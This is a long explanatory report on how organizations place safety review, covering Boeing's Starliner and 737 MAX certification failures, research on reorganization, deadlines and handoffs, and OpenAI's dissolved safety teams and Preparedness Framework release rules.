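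NASA also reclassified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes that this is the same category as Challenger and Columbia. Nobody had been hurt, but NASA cited the cost of the damage and the loss of maneuverability near the station, and said it used the label to recognize what could have happened, according to NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). NASA had treated its burnt O-rings the opposite way, worrying less after each safe landing. But the agency took about 20 months to apply the label to Starliner.

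The investigators made 61 recommendations, and NASA said it would not put another crew on Starliner until the technical problems were solved, according to Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar (2026). Engineers were still looking for the root cause of the failures 18 months after the capsule landed.

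## Boeing: the 737 MAX and the engineers who certified it

NASA could keep its astronauts off Boeing's capsule because its own engineers had studied the thrusters and were not satisfied. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew far less about the Boeing 737 MAX when it certified the airliner in March 2017, because Boeing employees had done most of the approval work on the agency's behalf. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Some Boeing engineers had asked about this weakness years earlier.

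### Delegated certification

A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner in the United States until the FAA finds that the design meets its safety rules. The agency does not have enough engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has authorized some of the manufacturers' employees to make findings on its behalf. Regulators in other countries do the same. The authorized employees know the product better than an outside inspector could, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

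The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its specialists. In 2005 it adopted a new system, Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009 and gave the authority to the company. Boeing now chose the engineers and its managers supervised them, while the FAA oversaw the unit as a whole. Boeing had always paid them, but the FAA lost much of its say in choosing them and its regular contact with them. In 2011 the transportation department's inspector general warned about the FAA's smaller role in approving the engineers, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

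The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgments about blame therefore call for some caution, but it draws on Boeing's emails and on interviews with the managers involved. A second inquiry by experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), criticized many of the same things in drier language.

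Boeing called the engineers who acted for the FAA authorized representatives. These embedded reviewers had a legal duty to the agency but reported to managers inside Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They also had trouble reaching the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that representatives with a problem had to try to solve it within Boeing's unit before taking it to the FAA. They could call the agency's engineers to clarify an accepted way of showing compliance, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

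Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programs. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.

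### How MCAS changed

The MAX updated an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat in a different position on the wing, and in some tight turns at high speed they made the nose rise too easily. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by automatically moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

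The MCAS software read the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from one of two sensors on the fuselage. In its first form, it also had to detect the strong forces of a tight turn before it would act, so a faulty angle sensor could not trigger it alone. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled badly when flying slowly and close to a stall, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Slow flight does not produce the forces of a tight turn, so Boeing dropped that condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed. A single faulty sensor could now trigger a much stronger MCAS in ordinary flight.

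Boeing relied on pilots to handle such a failure and assumed, based on FAA guidance, that they would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily correct. It would move the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second figure, which came from guidance for test pilots who know which failure to expect. MCAS could also activate again after a pilot corrected the movement.

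The numerical safety case had a weakness too. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in ten million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the airplane would be in the relevant flight conditions. This allowed a failure rate of one in ten thousand (0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001). The reviewers thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Relying on it also gives little protection against a bad sensor, which can make the software react as if the airplane were in those rare conditions when it isn't.

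### Who learned of the danger at Boeing

In November 2012, before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing engineers recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing replied that no rule had required it to tell the agency, and the committee agreed.

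Boeing employees met in 2013 to discuss what to call the MCAS software. They warned in their notes that if they stressed that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. Boeing later pointed out that the team had kept the name MCAS. The committee conceded that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing had called MCAS new in some of the material it gave the FAA. But an authorized representative, acting for the FAA, had approved a plan whose stated aim was to avoid extra scrutiny.

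Boeing had a large financial reason to limit pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the cost could have approached $400 million.

In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether the failure of one angle sensor could affect MCAS. Three months later, Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer, and its general manager approved the stronger version of MCAS. Teal told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, and had not heard about the simulator test. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Boeing did not reanalyse the effects of single or multiple failures after the redesign.

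A representative raised the sensor problem again after a test flight in June 2016, but Boeing's test pilots discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes. This was not yet normalization of deviance like NASA's, because MCAS had no record of safe flights to reassure anyone. The engineers had identified the right problems but had no power to require fixes.

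### Who learned of it at the FAA

Within hours after the MCAS redesign was approved in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

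The chief technical pilot seems not to have known about the change himself. In November 2016 he noticed in a simulator that MCAS was working at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had later deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. The chief technical pilot's lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

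The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that important certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described the same problem as information reaching "disconnected groups". Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to cover the use of MCAS at low speed, and its description of the software was scattered among revisions of documents for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the details and assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

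The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The agency's work after the first crash gives some reason for doubt, since it shows that regulators with full information could still approve a dangerous system if they asked only whether it complied with the rules. In January 2019, FAA staff began their first detailed analysis of MCAS, with a complete picture of how it worked. Their draft questioned some assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, but concluded that Boeing had followed the rules and that nothing required corrective action. The second crash happened before the FAA finished the report.

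### The crashes and Boeing's response

Pilots also lost information at a handoff. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia flew with a newly fitted angle sensor that gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warning messages but did not record that the crew had cut the power. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157.

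Investigators of the Lion Air crash found faults in maintenance, and better notes from the plane's earlier crew might have prevented it. Some commentators blamed the airline's maintenance or the pilots' training. But the Ethiopian Airlines pilots had received emergency instructions from the FAA before the second crash, and they also lost control. Three of the four pilots in the two crashes had at least 4,200 hours on 737s, though the fourth had only 207.

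Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the manuals had left out MCAS because pilots needed instructions for flying the airplane, not details of its systems. The reason in the 2013 notes was instead to avoid extra certification and training work. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly, and recommended the simulator training it had tried to avoid. The FAA asked a separate group of specialists to evaluate the new design, as its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains, and let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Under its 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

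### Did the 1997 merger cause the failure?

A popular explanation begins in 1997, when Boeing merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas. In this account, McDonnell Douglas executives turned a company run by engineers into one run for shareholders. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from the people who designed its airliners. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

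The merger, the move and Stonecipher's remark are well documented, as is the pressure on the MAX program. Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737 in December 2010, and American Airlines was close to buying hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing dropped its plans for a new airplane, which one analyst estimated would cost about $10 billion, and instead put new engines on the 737 for about $3 billion. In 2012, to save money, it cut 2,000 hours of work from the testing of the MAX's electronics and considered cutting 8,000 hours from its engineering flight simulator. Managers kept a clock in their conference room counting down to production milestones. Boeing also spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

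The link from the merger to MCAS is an inference. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure based its account of the cultural change mainly on press articles and on what current and former employees told its staff. Many of the employees described the same decline, which is some evidence for it, but they spoke after the crashes and had chosen to contact the investigators. The economist William Lazonick argued that money spent on shareholders might have gone to testing and safety analysis, but he did not show that managers had refused a particular MCAS test for lack of money.

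The timing also weakens this explanation. Boeing redesigned MCAS 19 years after the merger, and the 737 program was still based near Seattle, where the chief project engineer could find out how many sensors MCAS used without asking headquarters in Chicago. Boeing had trouble with single failures before the merger too. Investigators eventually traced two 737 crashes in 1991 and 1994, which killed 157 people, to a rudder valve that could jam and reverse the pilot's command. Boeing had disputed that the valve was the cause. Without the merger, Boeing would still have faced competition from Airbus and the same delegation rules.

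The merger may still have contributed by making managers more willing to put cost and schedule first, but the evidence is much stronger for the training target, the reporting lines and the documents that Boeing didn't update.

### The 2019 reorganization

Until September 2019, Boeing's senior engineers reported mainly to the business leaders of their airplane programs and only secondarily to the company's chief engineer. Boeing then changed its reporting lines so that engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop. This gave people with delivery targets less control over the engineers' careers, somewhat as a technical authority does at NASA.

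Boeing also created a central product safety organization to investigate accidents, review employees' concerns and oversee the unit that acted for the FAA. Its first head, Elizabeth Pasztor, had been that unit's lead administrator. She knew the delegated work well, but she now had to repair a system she had helped run. In January 2019, between the crashes, her deputy had urged the FAA to require only the lightest level of training on MCAS, which pilots could complete by reading.

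Pasztor reported both to Hyslop and to a new safety committee of Boeing's board. Less than two weeks after Boeing announced the changes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers have a safety function independent of the design organization, with authority to influence the design. Boeing's arrangement met this only in part because Hyslop was also in charge of the designers, although the safety staff could bypass him through the board committee.

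In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had required the FAA to appoint published its assessment, after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewing over 250 people. It concluded that the reorganization, by then more than four years old, had made it harder for managers to interfere with or retaliate against the engineers acting for the FAA. But it found that managers could still punish those engineers by limiting their pay or furloughing them first. It also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently, and that many employees did not understand the new safety procedures.

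### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and the pilots landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing since the airplane left Boeing's factory.

Workers there had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier could repair some rivets. Boeing required a record whenever anyone removed a part, as the US Navy does when anyone opens a certified system on a submarine. Nobody made the record, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts had gone back in. Only one member of the factory's 24-person door team had experience opening such a plug, and he was on vacation, an absence that the inspection should have made up for.

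In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems with removal records. These findings are weak evidence against the change in engineers' reporting lines, because the plug's design was sound and the mistake happened in manufacturing. They are stronger evidence against the central safety organization. Boeing had publicly said it would look for hazards across the company, but the NTSB found that its safety management system had not identified this hazard in advance.

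### Delegation in 2025 and 2026

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that partly reversed the 2009 change. Since 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new engineer a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. The law also protects these engineers' right to contact the FAA directly and makes it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with their work. Boeing still employs and pays its engineers who do this work.

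The FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years from June 2025. It has been slower to restore a separate power, to certify that each finished airplane is fit to fly, which it took from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. At the end of September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The inspectors could then compare their findings with Boeing's and spend more time on the production line.

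Two weeks before that, the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the engineers acting for the FAA to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The engineer had already determined that the airplane did not meet the standards.

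## What studies across many organizations found

Vioxx, the space shuttle and the 737 MAX are famous because they failed, so they are poor evidence of how often the same arrangements work. Reading only accident reports repeats the mistake of the Challenger managers, who left flights without damage out of their temperature comparison.

Suppose a company launches 1,000 products and ten do serious harm. Investigators find that managers had overruled an engineer's objection before eight of the ten. Whether such objections predicted harm depends on the other 990 launches. If managers overruled objections before 300 of the 1,000 launches, 2.7% of those launches did serious harm (8/300), against 0.3% of the rest (2/700), and the company should have listened. If they overruled objections before 800, the rate was 1% in both groups (8/800 and 2/200), and the objections did not help predict harm. An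 inquiry that looks only at the ten harmful launches can't distinguish between these two cases.

Researchers can get around this by comparing many products, teams or firms, including those where nothing went wrong. They usually count ordinary failures, such as software crashes and warranty repairs, because disasters are too rare to compare. They can seldom reorganize a company themselves, so most can show only that two things tend to occur together.

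### Staff departures and software faults

The study most directly about reorganization is Audris Mockus's (2010) analysis of a large telephone-switching program at Avaya, a successor to Bell. Customers reported more defects in code written close to an organizational change. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) summarizes Mockus's finding that departures did particular harm, while an influx of newcomers did not seem to matter, perhaps because new staff start on simple tasks. Mockus's measures of organizational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, though the code's technical complexity mattered more. The 20% figure does not mean that reorganization caused a fifth of the faults.

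The likely mechanism is the loss of tacit knowledge. Developers who leave take their knowledge of the decisions they made with them, and the people who inherit their code work more slowly and make more mistakes, according to the abstract by Peter Rigby, Mockus and colleagues in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021).

But the result did not hold up when Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (2015). After they allowed for the number of people working on each directory of code, directories with more people leaving or joining had fewer defects after release, which they had not expected. They point out that Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing when Mockus studied it, while Chrome was growing fast. Layoffs could damage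 software in ways that have little to do with lost knowledge, such as by demoralizing the people who stay.

Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, got a third answer from five open-source projects. They compared each module's bug fixes, relative to its size, with how much work newcomers, leavers and long-standing contributors had done on it. In three of the five projects, modules with more newcomers' work clearly needed more fixes. Work by people who had since left made no detectable difference in any of the five.

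This is the reverse of what Mockus found, but the evidence against newcomers is also weak. In four of the five projects, modules that got more work from developers who stayed also needed more fixes, so the newcomers may just have worked on modules where a lot was going on. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically but got no usable result. In every project, at least 80% of the developers were newcomers or leavers, so these teams also had a lot of experience with losing people.

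All three teams measured who came and went, or how much code they changed, but not what the people who left knew. A safety team of 20 that loses one person might lose very little, or might lose the only person who remembers why a particular test exists.

### The organization chart behind Windows Vista

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examines how work on a product crosses the boundaries between teams. It covers the 3,404 compiled program files in Microsoft's Windows Vista, which contained more than 50 million lines of code, and counts each file's failures in the first six months after release.

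For each file, they calculated eight figures from Microsoft's personnel records and its log of code changes, including how many engineers had edited the file and how many of them had left the company by the release date. They also identified the lowest manager on the organization chart whose staff had made more than three quarters of the edits. If that manager was far down the chart, one small group had done most of the work. If the edits came from all over the company, no manager below a senior executive could claim to own the file.

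The researchers used these figures to predict which files would be failure-prone. They fitted the model to a random two thirds of the files, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. On average, 87% of the files that the model flagged were failure-prone, and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone files. They also compared it with models using more traditional measures, this time across all 3,404 files:

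| Basis of the prediction | Flagged files that were failure-prone | Failure-prone files that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Links to other files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Surprisingly, personnel records gave better predictions than the list of bugs already found. But one of the eight "organizational" figures is the number of times anyone edited the file, which also appears in the model based on code changes. *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (2010), a later study of Vista, reports still better predictions, with both percentages well above 90. Its method uses spells of repeated changes to the same code and does not need an organization chart.

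The Vista data also cannot show that scattered ownership causes faults. Managers may send engineers from other teams to help fix a file, and its ownership will then look scattered because it was already faulty. Nobody at Microsoft moved a file from many teams to one to see whether it improved.

The same records show that few engineers worked on the same file in consecutive releases. An average of 31 engineers worked on each Vista file that came from an older release. Only two of them had changed that file for Windows Server 2003, the previous release, and another 15 had contributed code to earlier versions of Windows. An AI lab that keeps the same safety team through a reorganization may still have very few people who worked on the previous model's version of a particular safeguard.

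### Car parts and the engineers who design them

Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, looked more directly for missing communication. At one large car company, they compared how the parts of a vehicle depended on each other with how the people developing those parts communicated. Parts had more quality problems, measured by warranty repairs, where people communicated less than the connections between parts required.

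Hopp said in an interview with Reliable Plant that managers in the industry had told the researchers about 40% of their quality problems came from design and the rest from manufacturing. The researchers traced roughly 20% of the design problems to inadequate communication. That would be about 8% of all quality problems (0.4 × 0.2), if the managers' estimate is right. Hopp thought inadequate communication caused as many errors as individual engineers' mistakes did.

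Repairs peaked among parts with an intermediate number of connections, not among the most connected ones. This is possibly because everybody knows the most connected parts are difficult and monitors them, while moderately connected parts get less coordination than they need. An AI lab may likewise hold many meetings about whether its model can help build a weapon, and few about a filter that the product team maintains and the research team assumes is working.

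This study covers only one company, and most warranty repairs fix nuisances rather than defects that injure people. But it supports Lawrence and Lorsch's case for integrating roles, and warranty repairs are a better measure of failure than the economic performance that Lawrence and Lorsch used.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1997, the FDA has worked to review deadlines of six months for the most urgently needed drugs and ten months for most others, in return for fees from the industry. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) studied whether drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. By their count, 14% of these drugs, including Vioxx, left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest kind, compared with 3% of the others.

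The FDA disputed the data. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among the near-deadline drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready." Carpenter conceded that his team had omitted four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

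Those percentages amount to about 13 of the 88 drugs in one group and 11 drugs in the other. At the second group's rate, only about four of the 88 would have had problems, so the argument concerns roughly nine extra drugs over 13 years. A gap this wide would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. But if four of the 13 were listed by mistake, the difference would no longer be statistically significant on a simple test, and Carpenter's own correction involved about that many warnings.

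Hard cases may also take longer to review, so more of them would be decided near the deadline. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the comparison group included drugs that missed the deadline, and many of those were presumably hard cases too.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period and again found that decisions bunched before the deadline and that the drugs approved then did worse. Data on the FDA's meetings with outside advisers suggested that the problem may arise at the end of the review, when staff settle the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks. Reviewers in a hurry may correctly decide whether to approve a drug but give too little attention to the warnings doctors need.

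Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the earlier paper, replied with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both problems, they found no robust or significant link. But so few drugs had safety problems that a real effect of moderate size could easily fail to reach significance.

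Evidence from other countries makes the general idea more credible. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea around informal deadlines that carry no official penalty, such as the end of the year. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, about two and a half times the average for the other months. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays.

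Drugs approved in these surges later had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. Cohen and colleagues compared drugs for the same type of disease and accounted for market size and priority status. The December drugs were no more novel than the rest, and American application dates showed no sign that companies had timed their submissions to reach tired reviewers in December. When a regulator had approved few drugs before December, it approved especially large numbers that month, and those drugs had even more adverse effects.

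Cohen and colleagues think rushed reviewers lean towards approving drugs rather than rejecting them because everyone can count approvals straight away, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Reviewers at an AI company have the same reason to lean towards release when managers count launches each quarter.

The researchers roughly estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not observe how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they do not claim that rushing did more harm than good overall. But even a regulator that is generally too cautious has no good reason to relax its standards only in the last week of the month. The researchers suggest spreading approvals over the year, or holding back some drugs approved in busy periods for a second look.

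### How long a scare lasts

Safety reviewers may have more influence after an accident than a few years later. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, used the Challenger and Columbia accidents to build a theory of why. In this theory, a serious error pushes an organization towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. As the effect weakens over time, the organization returns to those aims, and the conditions for another error return.

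Researchers tested the theory on every company that introduced an FDA-approved drug in the United States between 1997 and 2004, a total of 146 firms according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* After a serious drug error, a firm ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles on the results, but this extra caution then declined.

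The drug data are a better test of the theory than NASA, because the theory came from the NASA case. But larger trials and more articles show where a firm directed its attention, not whether its patients were safer. Eight years is also a short time to observe a firm's full cycle. UT News' *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) lists reorganization, staff turnover and new executives among the causes of forgetting. But the researchers tested how firms responded to serious errors, not how much forgetting a reorganization causes.

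An organization that expects its caution to fade can schedule reminders, such as the Navy's annual training on the loss of Thresher. It can also write its rules for when to stop while people are still frightened.

### A better handover between doctors

Hospitals hand patients from one doctor to another at every change of shift, so researchers can study thousands of handoffs in a few months. For *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues introduced a structured handoff called I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada and compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change.

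The letters remind the departing doctor to say how ill the patient is, summarize the case, list what remains to be done and explain what might go wrong and how to respond. The last letter stands for "synthesis by receiver", in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back and asks questions. The hospitals also introduced a matching written document, trained the junior doctors and had senior doctors watch them and give feedback.

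Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

Starmer and colleagues had no control group, so they could not rule out that the hospitals were improving anyway. Two details of the study make this less likely. Injuries that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, whereas healthier patients or laxer record-keeping would probably have reduced those too. And the physicians who classified the errors did not know which period a case came from. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also introduced everything at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the written document, the training or the questions.

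An AI lab could copy the receiver's part of this fairly easily. Von Hippel's work suggests why it might help, since the person taking over can find out which facts matter while the person who knows them is still in the room. The rest transfers less well. Doctors repeat nearly the same handover every day, so practice and a fixed format help, while a lab releases few major models and each has new oddities. The two doctors also both want the patient to recover, whereas a product manager and an evaluator can have the kind of conflicting interests that Carlile described, and repeating the evaluator's concerns back to her does not resolve that conflict.

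### Ethics staff in technology companies

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 25 people whose jobs involved getting technology companies to consider AI ethics when developing products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches and to show results in companies that rewarded whatever they could measure.

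Their third difficulty was frequent reorganization. Much of their influence came from knowing whom to ask about a product and having persuaded that person to listen. When the company rearranged its teams, they lost access to that knowledge and had to rebuild the relationships. The researchers concluded that people who raised ethical problems took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups.

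Interviews are a good way to learn how a reorganization changes someone's working week, which none of the defect counts could show. They can't establish how common the problem is, and people who agree to talk to researchers about it may be unusually frustrated. No one checked whether products became more harmful after a reorganization. The paper came out only seven months after ChatGPT, so it mostly describes ethics staff in an earlier period, when few companies had a team testing whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

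### What remains untested

The evidence is strongest for structured handovers, because Starmer and colleagues changed how people worked and then counted injuries. The evidence against rushed approvals is also fairly good, although the part about the FDA's official deadlines depends on a handful of drugs. Cars had more faults where teams communicated poorly across boundaries, and software had more where ownership was scattered, but neither group of researchers redrew a boundary to see whether the faults went away. Staff departures were associated with more defects at Avaya and fewer at Chrome, which is too little evidence to support a general rule.

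None of these researchers tested where a lab building the most advanced AI models should put its safety review. That would mean comparing labs that keep reviewers in research with labs that put them in product or in a central office, and counting the harm their products did. Only a few labs build such models, and they differ in much more than how they are organized.

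## OpenAI: safety teams moved under research

OpenAI has reorganized its safety reviewers often enough to at least allow a comparison over time. In 2023 and 2024 it had four specialist safety teams, and it has since dissolved three of them. In July 2026 it put safety under a research executive. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether it also dissolved the fourth team that month.

### Where the teams went

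OpenAI announced the best known of these teams, Superalignment, in July 2023. The team was meant to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The remaining researchers joined other research teams.

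Three months later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo had resigned over safety concerns and was counting from outside the company, but the article named eight people who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and that OpenAI split the team up among others. The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had created in September 2024, explained the company's mission to employees and the public. It had seven people, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

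These three teams did research or gave advice. Two other groups did most of the work of checking models before release. Safety systems, which Johannes Heidecke took over from Lilian Weng in 2024, trained models to behave safely and built protections around them. Preparedness measured whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI gave it that job in December 2023, in a trial version of its release rules that also created a Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

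The Preparedness team changed leaders several times, a problem shared by the FDA's drug safety office, which had eight directors in ten years. OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down, Obsolete reported. OpenAI hired another head in early 2026. In most of these changes OpenAI moved people instead of dismissing them, so it kept much of what they knew. But they would have had to rebuild the contacts through which they heard about new models. Ethics staff interviewed by Ali, Christin and colleagues had to do this after each reorganization.

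### Who decides on a release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document for regulators in California and Europe, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to the 2025 framework for the details of who decides.

The rules cover only severe harms, which OpenAI defines as those that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks whether its models can help people make biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems or speed up AI research. It rates a model "High" if it makes a known route to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it opens a new route.

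Staff begin with automated evaluations, after deciding what score would be worrying. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker may get around refusals. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts.

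If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, and the evidence that they work. The group may then recommend release, ask for more tests of the protections, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones. Under the framework, the group's demands should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

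The Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations but can't stop a launch. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The framework gives the group no power to "filibuster", so he can decide without hearing from it, and it can't delay a launch by failing to answer. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group.

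The framework limits the chief executive. A model rated High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical must also have them during development. But he also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, much as NASA's manager for the shuttle's boosters could waive the launch constraint he himself had imposed.

OpenAI may also relax its safety requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the change adds no meaningful risk overall and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new version, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

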